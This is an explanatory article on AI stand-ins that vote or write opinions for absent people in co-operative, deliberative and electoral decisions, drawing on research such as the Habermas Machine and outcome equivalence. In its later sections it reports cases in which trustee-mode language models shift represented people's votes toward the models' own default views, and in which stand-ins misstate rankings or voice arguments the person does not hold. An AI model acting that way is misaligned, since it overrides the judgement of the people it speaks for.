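# AI models of a person's values as stand-ins in consensus-building and collective decisions

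## What is an AI stand-in, and what could it do in a group decision?

An AI stand-in is an AI system that takes part in a group decision in place of a particular person, called the represented person. It may write an opinion for her, comment on a draft, rank a list of options or cast a vote. Most current designs use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers also call stand-ins digital twins or digital representatives, and have proposed or built them for parliamentary bills, citizens' assemblies, shareholder votes and the distribution of donated food.

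Suppose that 101 members run a building together as a housing co-operative, with one vote each, and the board wants to raise the rent to pay for a new roof. The member in flat 14 works nights and will miss the meeting. She can go without a say or, if the rules allow it, give a neighbour her proxy. A third option would be a stand-in, an AI system that has some information about her views and speaks or votes for her. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys's account of a platform for such systems that they built in 2026, starts from nearly the same case, in which a tenant committee decides on a rent increase while most of the tenants are elsewhere.

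Every stand-in starts with a record of the person it represents, such as interviews, survey answers, past votes or writings. A developer uses this record to build a value model, the part of the stand-in that predicts what the person would prefer or say. Another component turns those predictions into the form the group uses, which may be a paragraph of text or a vote.

### Preferences, values and aggregation rules

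A preference is an ordering of particular options. The member in flat 14 would rather pay 4% more than 8% more, and 8% more than live under a leaking roof. A value is a more general and usually longer-lasting standard by which a person judges options, including ones nobody has yet proposed. Hers might be that no one should have to leave the building for lack of money. A neighbour who plans to move out next year may rank the options as she does, but for different reasons. They disagree only when the motion changes. If somebody at the meeting proposes an 8% rise with a hardship fund for poorer members, she may switch to it and he will not. Value models are usually scored on how well they predict answers and preferences, and a good score doesn't establish whether a model represents the values behind them.

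An aggregation rule is the procedure that turns individual votes, rankings or statements into one group result. The choice of rule can matter as much as the votes. Suppose the 101 members rank three options like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 8% rise | 4% rise | no rise |
| 20 | 4% rise | 8% rise | no rise |
| 40 | no rise | 4% rise | 8% rise |

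If the co-operative counts only first choices, the 8% rise wins with 41 votes, against 40 for no rise and 20 for the 4% rise. If it uses the same rankings to compare the options in pairs, the 4% rise beats the 8% rise by 60 to 41 and no rise by 61 to 40. The 4% rise also wins under the Borda rule, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. It gets 121 points, against 102 for the 8% rise and 80 for no rise.

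Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) formalise this in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. Each participant *i* has a type θ<sub>i</sub>, which captures her preferences over the set of possible outcomes Ω. A social choice function *h*: Θ → Ω assigns an outcome to every combination of types. In a real meeting, the group can't observe θ<sub>i</sub> directly. It observes only people's behaviour, meaning their ballots and their words, and a stand-in replaces this behaviour.

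### How a record becomes an opinion or a vote

Records differ greatly in depth. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds for the same 1,052 American adults. The thinnest was a demographic profile (age, gender, race and the like), followed by a one-paragraph self-description. The richer ones were the person's answers to long questionnaires, the transcript of a two-hour spoken interview with an AI interviewer (about 6,500 words on average), and the two combined. The interview covered life stories as well as opinions, so the model had to infer many of its answers from what people had said about their families, work and troubles.

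Past choices are another source. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Volunteers chose between pairs of policies, drawn from a set of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. For flat 14, the equivalent would be her votes on earlier motions. That record is short, but it shows what she did when something was at stake.

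There are three common ways to make a value model from such material. With prompting, the developer leaves the language model unchanged and gives it the record, the question and an instruction to answer as this person would. With stored memory, the system keeps written notes on the person, adds to them after each interview and consults them for each new decision. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that works this way. Fine-tuning changes the model's internal parameters by training it on examples. To predict a person's answers, Park and colleagues fine-tuned one model on other participants' records and their answers to the same questions. A co-operative could do this only after many members had answered the rent question, and by then the board would already know much of what it wanted to find out.

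A stand-in can produce a vote, a ranking, an opinion or a critique, depending on what the group asks for. A vote is simplest, since the options are fixed and the model only has to pick one. For a ranking, the model can score each option by how much the person would probably agree with it, and the system then sorts the options by score. An opinion is harder because the model has to supply reasons as well as a position, and a language model can easily produce fluent reasons whether or not they are the person's own. A critique requires the most from the record, because the stand-in must accept or object to a text that did not exist when the person was interviewed.

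### Simulating, mediating and representing

The same value model can serve three quite different purposes, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

One use is to simulate people in order to test a procedure. Before the real meeting, the board could try a ballot with three options and a plain yes or no on 101 simulated members to see which works better. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, ran experiments of this kind in Korea. They asked 640 fictional citizens eight policy questions and put them into debates of six at a time. They then built agents from the records of 498 real people who had answered the first survey of a 2017 deliberative poll (a poll that questions people before and after they discuss an issue) on two nuclear reactors. This was still simulation, since the result did not affect anyone's vote. The simulated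 public matched the real one so poorly that Jang and colleagues recommend the method for finding arguments but advise against using it to describe a population. An error in this kind of use misleads the board about its members but does not take away anyone's vote.

The second purpose is mediation. A mediator here is a system that helps a group find common ground without speaking for any one member. The members are present, even if only online, and give their own views.

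In representation, a stand-in acts for an absent person, and its output enters the decision as her contribution. Low and colleagues draw much the same three-way distinction, but their last category also requires that the person be able to inspect and correct what the system said for her. That is a sensible requirement for a stand-in, but it fits less well in the definition. A system that votes for the member in flat 14 without reporting back to her gives her more reason to complain, but it is still acting for her.

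Evidence that a model works in one role doesn't show that it would work in another. A model may forecast the overall split among 101 members well enough to test a ballot design but still get the member in flat 14 wrong, because errors about individual members can cancel out in the total. Similarly, if the people in the room are pleased with an AI mediator, that doesn't show it could replace someone who stayed away.

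### The Habermas Machine

The clearest example of a mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built at Google DeepMind and tried out on several thousand people in the United Kingdom. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The procedure has four stages:

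1. Opinions. Each member of a small group, usually of five, writes a paragraph in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. People had five minutes and wrote 65 words on average.
2. Draft statement. One language model writes many candidate statements for the group. A second, the personalised reward model, takes each member's paragraph and predicts how far its writer would agree with each candidate. The system turns these scores into one predicted ranking per person and holds a simulated election on them. Members then see the leading candidates and rank them for themselves, and the winner becomes the draft.
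3. Critiques. Each member writes, again in private, what is wrong with the draft or missing from it.
4. Revised statement. The system generates new candidates from the opinions, the draft and the critiques, and repeats the election. Members rank the results and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

A round takes about fifteen minutes, and members never talk to one another. The elections use a voting rule under which near-identical drafts do not split the vote. One such rule is the Schulze method, which compares candidates in pairs, much as in the rent example.

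To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to mediate. The researchers trained these amateurs and promised them a bonus for statements that the group liked. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead. The comparison covered only first drafts, since the human mediators had no critique stage. The critiques did help the machine, as 64% to 68% of people's final choices in three further sets of groups favored the revised statement over the first one. Groups also ended less divided than they began, which did not happen when people exchanged opinions without a mediator.

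The personalised reward model is the part of the system most relevant to stand-ins. It models a person's values from a single paragraph written minutes earlier. In a later discussion of the system, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report that the simulated election, which uses the model's predictions, contributed more than any other component to statements that groups endorsed. They also stress that the predictions should be equally accurate for everyone, since a model that misreads people who write in non-standard English would put them at a disadvantage in that election. In the experiments such mistakes did little harm, because participants ranked the statements themselves and could write a critique if the draft had missed their point.

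The co-operative could use this procedure to decide about its roof, though it has 101 members, far more than the groups in the study. For large bodies, Tessler and colleagues suggest forming virtual tables of about ten people, finding a statement for each table and then merging the statements in further rounds, but this still needs testing. The procedure would not help the member in flat 14, because it needs an opinion and a critique from her. Jarrett and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of the Habermas Machine, moved from mediation to representation by training language models to write a given participant's opinion and critique in the same procedure. If the model misrepresents an absent participant, nobody at the table can notice the error.

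### From augmented democracy to language-model agents

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) traces proposals for software that acts as a citizen's political proxy back to at least 2005. César Hidalgo, who directs the Center for Collective Learning, proposed the version that became widely known, which he called augmented democracy. He first described the idea to friends and a newspaper editor in Santiago de Chile in January 2018 and gave a TED talk about it soon afterwards.

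In the talk *A bold idea to replace politicians*, Hidalgo points out that a single United States Congress considered more than 6,000 bills in the House and more than 3,000 in the Senate. Under direct democracy, every citizen would have to judge them all, and citizens have neither the time nor the knowledge. So he proposes giving each citizen a software representative. She would train it on her reading habits, her social media or psychological tests, and use an open market to choose the algorithm that predicts her votes. She could let it decide without asking her if she trusted it, have it ask her before every decision, or choose something in between.

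Hidalgo is more cautious in *Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers to common questions, than the talk's title suggests. He wants unofficial, non-binding experiments, says he does not want to replace existing democracies, and admits that the technology of the day could not yet produce competent digital twins. He also points out that if every twin copied the vote of its owner's member of congress, the system would reproduce present-day democracy exactly. Augmented democracy adds a range of options between that arrangement and one in which the twins settle most questions.

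Computer scientists were meanwhile building narrower systems. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a method that learns a model of each voter from her choices between pairs of alternatives, then uses the models to cast votes. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) calls such systems virtual democracy. Their test cases include self-driving cars, kidney exchange and food rescue. The food rescue case came closest to the co-operative. For *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year with the donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff of 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Each participant built a model of her own views on who should receive a donation. The models ranked the possible recipients, the Borda rule combined the rankings, and staff received the result as a recommendation. These systems could only choose from a list and could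 not give a meeting reasons for objecting to a draft.

Language models removed that limit. In the Brazilian experiment, Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six of them on people's choices between policies. The models predicted further choices better than a rule that assumed each voter agreed with the whole programme of the candidate on her side. In 2025, Jarrett and colleagues presented models that write opinions and critiques. By 2026, members of the public were using such agents on Habermolt and in a study by Anthis and colleagues, where 746 people tried an agent that interviewed them and then argued on their behalf.

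### Three questions of trust

Suppose the co-operative lets the stand-in for flat 14 take part. A member may object for any of three reasons, and answering one does not settle the others.

The complaint may be about accuracy, that is, whether the stand-in said what she would have said. Only her own answers can show this, and people sometimes answer the same question differently when asked again.

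Or it may be about whether the group's decision would be the same without the stand-in's errors. Suppose the stand-in's vote in the ballot above is one of the 41 for the 8% rise, but she would have put no rise first. If the co-operative counts first choices, that one wrong ballot changes the winner, because the no-rise option should have won by 41 to 40. If it compares the options in pairs, the 4% rise wins with or without the error.

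The remaining objection is that even a stand-in that is never wrong may lack the authority to speak for the person. A husband of thirty years may know exactly how his wife would vote, but the returning officer will still refuse to take her ballot from him unless she has made him her proxy. Low and Duys, who want AI agents to represent people, accept that learning a person's preferences does not give an agent the authority to act on them.

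## What would make a stand-in faithful to its person?

Jarrett and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, argue that a stand-in represents someone well if the group's process has the same expected results for people as it would have had with the real person in it. This standard, called outcome equivalence, differs from the more obvious test of comparing the stand-in's words and votes with the person's own. The stand-in for flat 14 could pass even if it worded everything differently from the member, and it could fail because of a few errors if they changed the expected results.

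### Participants, mechanism and outcome

The formal account starts from a set of participants and a mechanism that turns their contributions into a result. The mechanism can be a rule for counting ballots or a system that writes statements, like the Habermas Machine. Each step of the process has a state *x*, which contains what the participants respond to, and each participant *i* takes an action *u*<sub>i</sub>, such as giving an opinion or casting a vote. The mechanism τ combines the state and the actions into the next state. The final state is the outcome ω.

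In the Habermas Machine's procedure, the question is the first state, the opinions are the first actions, and the revised statement is the outcome. The co-operative's ballot on the rent has just one step.

A participant's behaviour π<sub>i</sub> gives the probability of each possible action in each state. It must be probabilistic because a person could word the same objection in many ways, and on another day might not raise it at all. The payoff *g*<sub>i</sub>(ω, θ<sub>i</sub>) measures how good the outcome ω is for someone with the preferences θ<sub>i</sub>. A stand-in replaces a person's behaviour at some or all of the steps, but the payoff is still the person's.

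### Copying as a test

The strictest standard would require a clone, a model that is exactly as likely as the person to produce any given text in any situation. Jarrett and colleagues think matching behaviour like this is both too strong and too weak a test.

Requiring a stand-in to write exactly what its person would write is too strict a test, because much of what people write makes no difference to the result. If the member in flat 14 writes "I cant afford 8%" and her stand-in writes "I cannot afford 8%", the difference would count as an error, though no sensible mechanism would treat the two messages differently. One could in principle split each action into a relevant and an irrelevant part, roughly its meaning and its form, and test only the relevant part. But nobody has a clean way to make the split, and which parts are relevant depends on the mechanism.

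Scoring the similarity of each text separately is too weak a test because a deliberation has several steps. If the stand-in's opinion is slightly off, the draft changes, and everyone, including the stand-in, then comments on a different draft. A model can therefore score well on each text and still lead the group far from where the person would have led it. This objection doesn't apply to an exact clone, which would leave the later steps unchanged, but every real model is an imperfect copy. A similarity score doesn't show whether the model's errors are trivial, like a missing apostrophe, or reverse the meaning, like a missing "not".

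### Three kinds of equivalence

Jarrett and colleagues compare the real participants' behaviour, π\*, with a version π̃ in which stand-ins replace some or all of them. The two can be equivalent in three senses:

1. Same behaviour. In every state, π̃ gives every action the same probability as π\*. This is the clone.
2. Same effect at each step. Take any function *Q* that assigns a value to the next state and to what people do there. On average, that value is the same under π̃ as under π\*.
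3. Same expected payoff at the end. Individual steps may differ, but once the whole process has run, each participant's average payoff is the same.

The mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argued that such a program does not need a full model of its surroundings. It needs one that gives the same results when it calculates the value of its options. The basic step in that calculation is the Bellman update:

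(B<sub>π,τ</sub>*Q*)(*x*, *u*) = E[*Q*(*x*′, *u*′)]

Here *x*′ is the next state, which the mechanism τ produces from *x* and *u*, and *u*′ is what people with behaviour π then do. Stepwise equivalence means that π\* and π̃ give the same update for every mechanism and every *Q* under consideration. Equivalence at the end means only that they give the same result after the whole chain of updates, from the final payoff back to the start.

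These conditions nest. A clone has the same effect at each step, and if every step has the same effect then so does the chain. The reverse does not hold. Suppose the member in flat 14 opens some of her critiques with "With respect" and her stand-in opens all of them that way, but the two agree on everything of substance. A *Q* that gave points for polite openings would tell them apart at a single step. If no one's final payoff depends on such openings, however, the expected payoffs at the end are equal. Jarrett and colleagues prove the general version of this with a stand-in that copies the relevant part of the person's behaviour and fixes the irrelevant part. They conclude that equality at the end is the better definition of representation, and they turn it into a measure:

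Representativity(π\*, π̃) = max<sub>τ, *Q*</sub> *L*( E<sub>π\*,τ</sub>[*Q*(ω)], E<sub>π̃,τ</sub>[*Q*(ω)] )

*Q*(ω) is now a list of payoffs, one for each participant, and *L* measures how far apart the two lists are. Despite the name, a lower score is better, and zero means no difference. Because the score is a maximum, it reflects the worst case among the mechanisms and payoffs considered.

So somebody has to decide which mechanisms and payoffs to consider, and that choice can change whether a stand-in counts as faithful. If every conceivable payoff counts, the stand-in must lead to each outcome with exactly the same probability as the person would. If only one payoff counts, the test is much looser, because the stand-in only has to match the person's expected payoff. Suppose a neighbour's payoff is 10 points if the rent stays the same, 5 if it rises by 4% and 0 if it rises by 8%. If his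 own participation would always lead to the 4% rise, and his stand-in's would lead to no rise or an 8% rise with equal probability, his expected payoff is 5 either way. The stand-in passes the test, though he would hardly consider the results the same.

### Faithful under one voting rule and not another

In the rent ballot, one wrong first choice changed the winner under one rule but not under another. Stand-ins can also change a result when they get every first choice right. Suppose a committee of five is choosing among three roofing firms, A, B and C. Two members rank them A, B, C, and the other three rank them B, A, C. The first two members are away, and their stand-ins both report A, C, B, which has the right first choice but swaps the other two firms.

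| Ballots for the two absent members | First choices only | Borda count (2, 1, 0 points) |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (their real rankings) | B 3, A 2 | B 8, A 7, C 0 |
| A, C, B (their stand-ins' rankings) | B 3, A 2 | A 7, B 6, C 2 |

Under a plurality vote, which counts only first choices, B wins 3 to 2 with or without the error. Under the Borda count, the error changes the winner of the contract from B to A. If only one of the two stand-ins had made the error, A and B would have tied at 7 points each.

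The order of the second and third choices is irrelevant under plurality and relevant under Borda. The two stand-ins therefore get a perfect score of zero if plurality is the only mechanism considered, but not if Borda is also considered. A developer who tests a stand-in only on first choices learns little about how it would do in a ranked vote. The gap between the information the two rules require grows with the number of options. *The Communication Complexity of Instant-Runoff Voting* (2026) cites a 2005 result by Conitzer and Sandholm that plurality needs little more from each voter than one name, while Borda can need the full ranking. With five options, there are 5 possible plurality ballots and 120 possible rankings.

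The absent members also benefited from the mistake. Their preferred firm, A, won because their stand-ins ranked its strongest rival last, which voters sometimes do on purpose. If a firm's Borda points are also its payoffs, each absent member gains a point and each of the other three members loses one. Jarrett and colleagues' definition requires equal payoffs, so this gain counts as a failure. That seems right, since the other three lost the firm that would have won with accurate rankings, and the absent members never asked their stand-ins to vote this way.

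In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) measured how the voting rule affects how well language models reproduce real votes. They gave the models survey and voter-record data about each person, then had them vote on that person's behalf in three American national elections and a 2023 vote on how to spend a public budget in Aarau, Switzerland. In the American elections, which had two options, the model's and the individual voter's choices agreed on an average of 84.5% of pairs of options. In the actual Aarau vote, which had many projects and more complex ballots, they agreed on 5.7%.

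The winning projects matched much better than the ballots did, and the rule for choosing winners made a large difference. One rule funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Another, called equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget, to be spent only on projects that voter chose. Under equal shares and a second proportional rule, Phragmén's, the match between the AI's winners and the people's averaged 69.9%, which was 31.6% higher than under the popularity rule. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which makes matches more likely, but most of its advantage remained when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners. In Aarau, the AI's ballots got most individual voters wrong, but the winners alone would have made those ballots look accurate.

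### The experiment with written critiques

Jarrett and colleagues tried out their standard on data from the Habermas Machine project, which covered 1,662 episodes and 2,290 participants in the United Kingdom. In each episode, a group of three to five people worked on one question through the machine, and each group dealt with three questions. The researchers held back 330 episodes with 462 people for testing, so neither these people nor their questions appeared in the training data.

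The stand-ins were two versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. They wrote only the critique in each episode, while the participants wrote their own opinions. Each stand-in could read its person's opinion on the question under discussion, as well as their earlier opinions and critiques on other questions. The stand-in for flat 14 would have a harder job, because she has not written anything about the roof. Of the several kinds of record compared, the earlier opinions and critiques helped most. Models given only a demographic profile did much worse, and adding the profile to the earlier writings made hardly any difference.

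The researchers first tested how well the models predicted the critiques people had written. Fine-tuned models did better, and so did larger ones. In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave the country if it was too severe. The small fine-tuned model's critique expressed agreement with the draft but left out the warning, while the large fine-tuned model's critique included both. Without fine-tuning, the large model produced a critique that expressed doubt that the tax would help at all.

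Next, they replaced either one critique in the group or all of them, ran the mediator again and compared the new revised statement with the one it had produced from the real critiques. A payoff model much like the Habermas Machine's personalised reward model estimated how much each replaced person would agree with the statements; the participants did not rate the new ones themselves. Estimated agreement fell clearly when the critiques came from models without fine-tuning. With fine-tuned models it fell little or not at all, whether they replaced one person or the whole group.

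A second check used another language model, PaLM 2, to judge the statements. When the researchers replaced the whole group, the weakest stand-ins came out 30% below the real critiques, and the large fine-tuned model did notably better than the rest. When they replaced one person, all the stand-ins did about equally well, and even the weakest was only 13% below the real critiques. Jarrett and colleagues think the mediator was the likely reason, because they had noticed it disregarding outlying critiques.

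That is a serious weakness in the test. Suppose the member in flat 14 is the only one who objects to a draft, and the mediator would have ignored her objection. A stand-in that misstates or omits it leads to the same statement and gets a good score. If the mediator ignored everybody, every stand-in would count as perfectly representative. The test is least informative for people whose views are unusual in their group, and they probably have the most to lose from a bad stand-in.

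In an earlier study from the same project, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) left some members' opinions out of the group statement without telling them. On a seven-point scale, these members agreed with the statement 0.47 points less than those whose opinions the system had used. If leaving out a person's opinion altogether lowers her agreement by about half a point, average agreement is a weak way to tell a good stand-in from a poor one.

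The payoff model also adds some uncertainty. Bakker and colleagues trained the first version on people's ratings of statements, but excluded about a third of the raters because their ratings differed too much when they saw the same statement twice. Such a model may be less reliable for less consistent people. Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement would be a firmer basis than their estimates.

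The experiment also does not fully test the formula, because it used one mediator and one payoff model and averaged the results over the replaced participants, whereas the formula is about the worst case. The good result for whole groups may also not carry over to other settings. When agents replaced all the members of 100 groups in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026), they reached full consensus far more often than the people had.

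Jarrett and colleagues first presented this work at a workshop in 2023, with models from that time. Present-day models would very likely write better critiques, so the results are a poor guide to what a stand-in could do now. A better model would not fix the weakness in the test, though, because that comes from the mediator. The researchers wanted to simulate deliberations to improve the procedure. They did not propose putting their stand-ins into real meetings, and they say they do not advocate using the models in place of accountable humans.

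### What equal outcomes can hide

Outcome equivalence can hold while a stand-in misrepresents its person, because errors can cancel. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, show this with a model of two people whose stand-ins each report a number, which the group then averages. On average, each report is a mixture of the person's true preference θ and the AI's default view μ, the answer it gives when it knows nothing about her:

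E[θ′] = λθ + (1 − λ)μ

The weight λ on a person's own view θ rises from 0 to 1 as she tells the system more about herself. For two people, A and B, the group's decision differs from the true average of their views by half of |(1 − λ<sub>A</sub>)(θ<sub>A</sub> − μ) + (1 − λ<sub>B</sub>)(θ<sub>B</sub> − μ)|, where μ is the default view. If A and B lie on opposite sides of the default view, the two terms have opposite signs and can add up to zero.

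Suppose the co-operative sets the rent rise by averaging, the default view is 4% and λ is one half. One member wants 2% and another wants 6%. Their stand-ins report 3% and 5%, which are both wrong, but the average is still 4%, as it would be with the members' own figures. If the two instead want 6% and 8%, their stand-ins report 5% and 6%. The group then settles on 5.5% rather than 7%, at the expense of people who share an uncommon view.

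Sometimes one member gains from another's bad stand-in. If one wants 4% and the other 8%, but their stand-ins report 4% and 6%, the decision moves from 6% to 5%. Chen and colleagues measure each person's loss by the squared distance between the decision and what she wanted. By that measure, the total loss rises from 8 to 10, while the loss of the member who wanted 4% falls from 4 to 1. An average over the group can hide this shift. The definition by Jarrett and colleagues is better here because it keeps a separate payoff for each person. Replacing one person at a time also helps. In the case of 2% and 6%, replacing only the first member gives an average of 4.5% instead of 4%, which exposes the error.

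Other versions of the outcome standard are looser still. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulates groups that vote repeatedly, with stand-ins for the absent voters. One of its measures counts a round as a success if the winner is what either the full group or the voters present would have chosen. A stand-in that always cast an empty ballot would score 100%, because it would never change the result. The paper's measure of dry spells, the number of rounds in a row that a voter goes without a result she approves of, is more useful because it follows one person over time. It could reveal a stand-in that regularly failed her even if the group's average looked good.

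All such tests need a result to compare with the stand-in's. Jarrett and colleagues had the real critiques and could run the mediator twice, and in a simulation the true votes are known. When the member in flat 14 misses the meeting, there is nothing to compare with. The co-operative could test outcome equivalence only for meetings she took part in, and would have to assume that the stand-in does as well when she is away.

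The standard also does not cover what a stand-in says in her name. Suppose it argues for the hardship fund by saying that the richer tenants are greedy, which she does not believe. If the fund passes by the same margin, her payoff is the same. This may do limited harm in the Habermas Machine's procedure, where critiques are private, but at an open meeting her neighbours would hear the argument and might hold it against her. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that proposals for digital representatives, including the one by Jarrett and colleagues, assume that AI agents reason roughly as citizens would. Outcome equivalence, as a definition, does not make this assumption. But her reasons matter when a draft contains something new, because a stand-in that reached her past conclusions by different reasoning may disagree with her about the new part.

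Asking people whether they are satisfied with a process doesn't show whether they recognise the stand-in's words as their own either, so the two need to be measured separately. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, participants were more satisfied when they took part themselves than when an agent represented them, but their judgements of whether the agent had been accurate or had said things they would not say explained almost none of that difference.

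The formalism can be repaired, because a state can contain the whole history of the discussion. The payoff could then depend on what a stand-in said as well as on the final decision. But fewer features of her behaviour would count as irrelevant, and the test would move back towards requiring the stand-in to copy her. How closely it needs to match her behaviour depends on who will see its contribution. For a secret ballot on the three roofing firms, it is enough to check the ranking under the rule that the committee will use, but if the stand-in writes a letter to the neighbours, someone has to check the letter itself.

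## Which of a person's values should it speak for?

Jarrett and colleagues define a faithful stand-in in terms of a person's preferences, θ, which they take as given. In practice, somebody has to decide what counts as her preferences, because what she says now, what she would say after reflection and what would be good for her can differ.

Suppose the co-operative has narrowed its choice to a rent rise of 4% or 8%. The member in flat 14 has told her stand-in that she wants 4%. According to the surveyor's report, which she hasn't read, 4% would pay only for patches and the roof would leak again within three years. If she had read it, she would accept 8%, but only with a hardship fund, because she doesn't want anyone to have to leave. She herself would be better off with 8%, with or without the fund, because the damage to her top-floor flat would cost her more than the extra rent.

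If the board proposes 8% without a fund, her present and considered opinions both favour 4%, but 8% would be better for her welfare. If the board adds the fund, only her present opinion still favours 4%.

Even a person's present opinion can be learned either from what she says or from what she chooses. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) tested one AI agent that learned people's preferences from what they wrote and another that learned from their choices. For about three-quarters of people, the agent that learned from choices did at least as well as the one that learned from writing. People were bad at telling which agent was more accurate for them. When the two differed, 56% of people handed their decisions to the better one, which is not clearly better than guessing.

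### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long argued about a similar choice for human representatives. A delegate says what the represented person would say, while a trustee uses their own judgement of what is good for that person. The classic defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, which he gave in 1774 as one of the city's members of Parliament. His fellow member had told voters that his will ought to be subservient to theirs. Burke replied that a representative owes voters his judgement, and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

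One of his reasons applies directly to stand-ins. Voters who give binding instructions decide before the discussion, perhaps three hundred miles from the people who hear the arguments. A stand-in has the same fault if it arrives with an instruction to vote for 4% and keeps to it whatever the surveyor tells the meeting.

Burke, though, wanted members of Parliament to serve the good of the whole nation rather than each voter's welfare, if necessary against the interests of Bristol. Rehfeld (2009), in *Representation Rethought*, separates three questions that are usually debated as one: whose good a representative should aim at, whose judgement they should rely on, and how far they should respond to the threat of losing the job. A stand-in could rely on its own judgement and still aim only at the good of the member in flat 14. If it aimed at the good of the whole building, it would be hard to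 say how the vote was hers. And if all 101 members had such stand-ins, built on the same language model, the votes would probably be so similar that collecting them would add little to asking the model once.

The main argument for a delegate is that the person it represents can check it. She knows what she thinks about the rent, so she can tell when the stand-in gets her view wrong. She is also entitled to base her vote on bad reasons, since the co-operative doesn't test members on the surveyor's report before counting their votes. The main argument against is that a strict delegate repeats her mistakes, including ones she would be glad to have corrected.

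A trustee stand-in, which acts on its own judgement of what is good for a person, can correct mistakes in her stated views. But it is much harder to show that the trustee was right, because her answers can't settle what is good for her. Voters can choose a human trustee whose judgement they trust, and different places choose different people. Trustee stand-ins built on one model would all apply the same judgement.

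### What she would want if she knew more

A stand-in could instead follow her considered opinion. The best-known version of this idea comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI acting on behalf of all humanity should aim at whatever people would agree in wanting if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

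An example on the forum LessWrong applies extrapolation to one person. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, because he doesn't know that the diamond is in box B. Handing him box B gives him what he wanted, though not what he asked for. Extrapolation is appealing because it corrects Fred's mistake without changing his goal, whereas a trustee might decide that he would be better off without a diamond.

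Fred is an easy case, because his goal is clear and he is wrong about only one fact. The member in flat 14 is wrong about a fact too, but her reaction to the surveyor's report would depend on how she weighs a dry flat against her neighbours' rent. It is even less clear what she would want if she were more the person she wishes she were. A priest and an economist would guide her reflection in different directions, so a system that predicts the result has to choose a direction for her. Nobody can check the prediction, because the wiser version of her doesn't exist.

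She may also resent it. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and tried to do things on his behalf.

It is usually simpler to send her the surveyor's report and ask again. If she changes her mind, the stand-in can follow her new opinion as an ordinary delegate. Extrapolation is needed only when nobody can reach her, or when the proposal changes during the meeting. The model must then predict how an argument would affect her, which is a different skill from predicting her present opinion.

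### Trustee prompts and invented voters

*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when language models act as trustees. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 varied, imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents), and four models then voted on these people's behalf on two groups of policies. Experts disagree about the first group, which included a higher minimum wage and more immigration. They largely agree about the second, which covered carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination.

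As delegates, the models read a biography and predicted how the person would vote. As trustees, they estimated how good each result would be for the person, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the short term and in the long term. A formula then combined the two estimates:

*U*<sub>yes</sub>(α) = α*u*<sub>short, yes</sub> + (1 − α)*u*<sub>long, yes</sub>

The same formula gives *U*<sub>no</sub>, and the trustee votes yes if *U*<sub>yes</sub> is larger. A low α gives more weight to the long term. In a second version, the models scored six five-year periods, numbered *t* = 0 to 5, and the total was the sum of α<sup>*t*</sup>*u*<sub>t</sub>. A high α gives more weight to the future in that version.

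One biography describes Maria, a Republican manager who lives with her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. The formula therefore gives a yes whenever α, the weight on the short term, is below one half, so whoever sets α decides the vote cast for Maria.

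Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its default view, without a biography. On contested policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards that view:

| Votes on contested policies that matched the default view | Delegate | Long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
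| Republican profiles, all models | 19% | 62% |
| Independent profiles, all models | 78% | 81% |
| Democratic profiles, all models | 92% | 86% |
| Incomes under $50,000, all models | 54% | 76% |
| Incomes over $100,000, all models | 73% | 78% |

Average support for more immigration, which all four models favoured by default, rose from 59% to 92%. Republican profiles moved most, followed by low-income profiles. Democratic profiles moved slightly away from the default view, probably because they started close to it.

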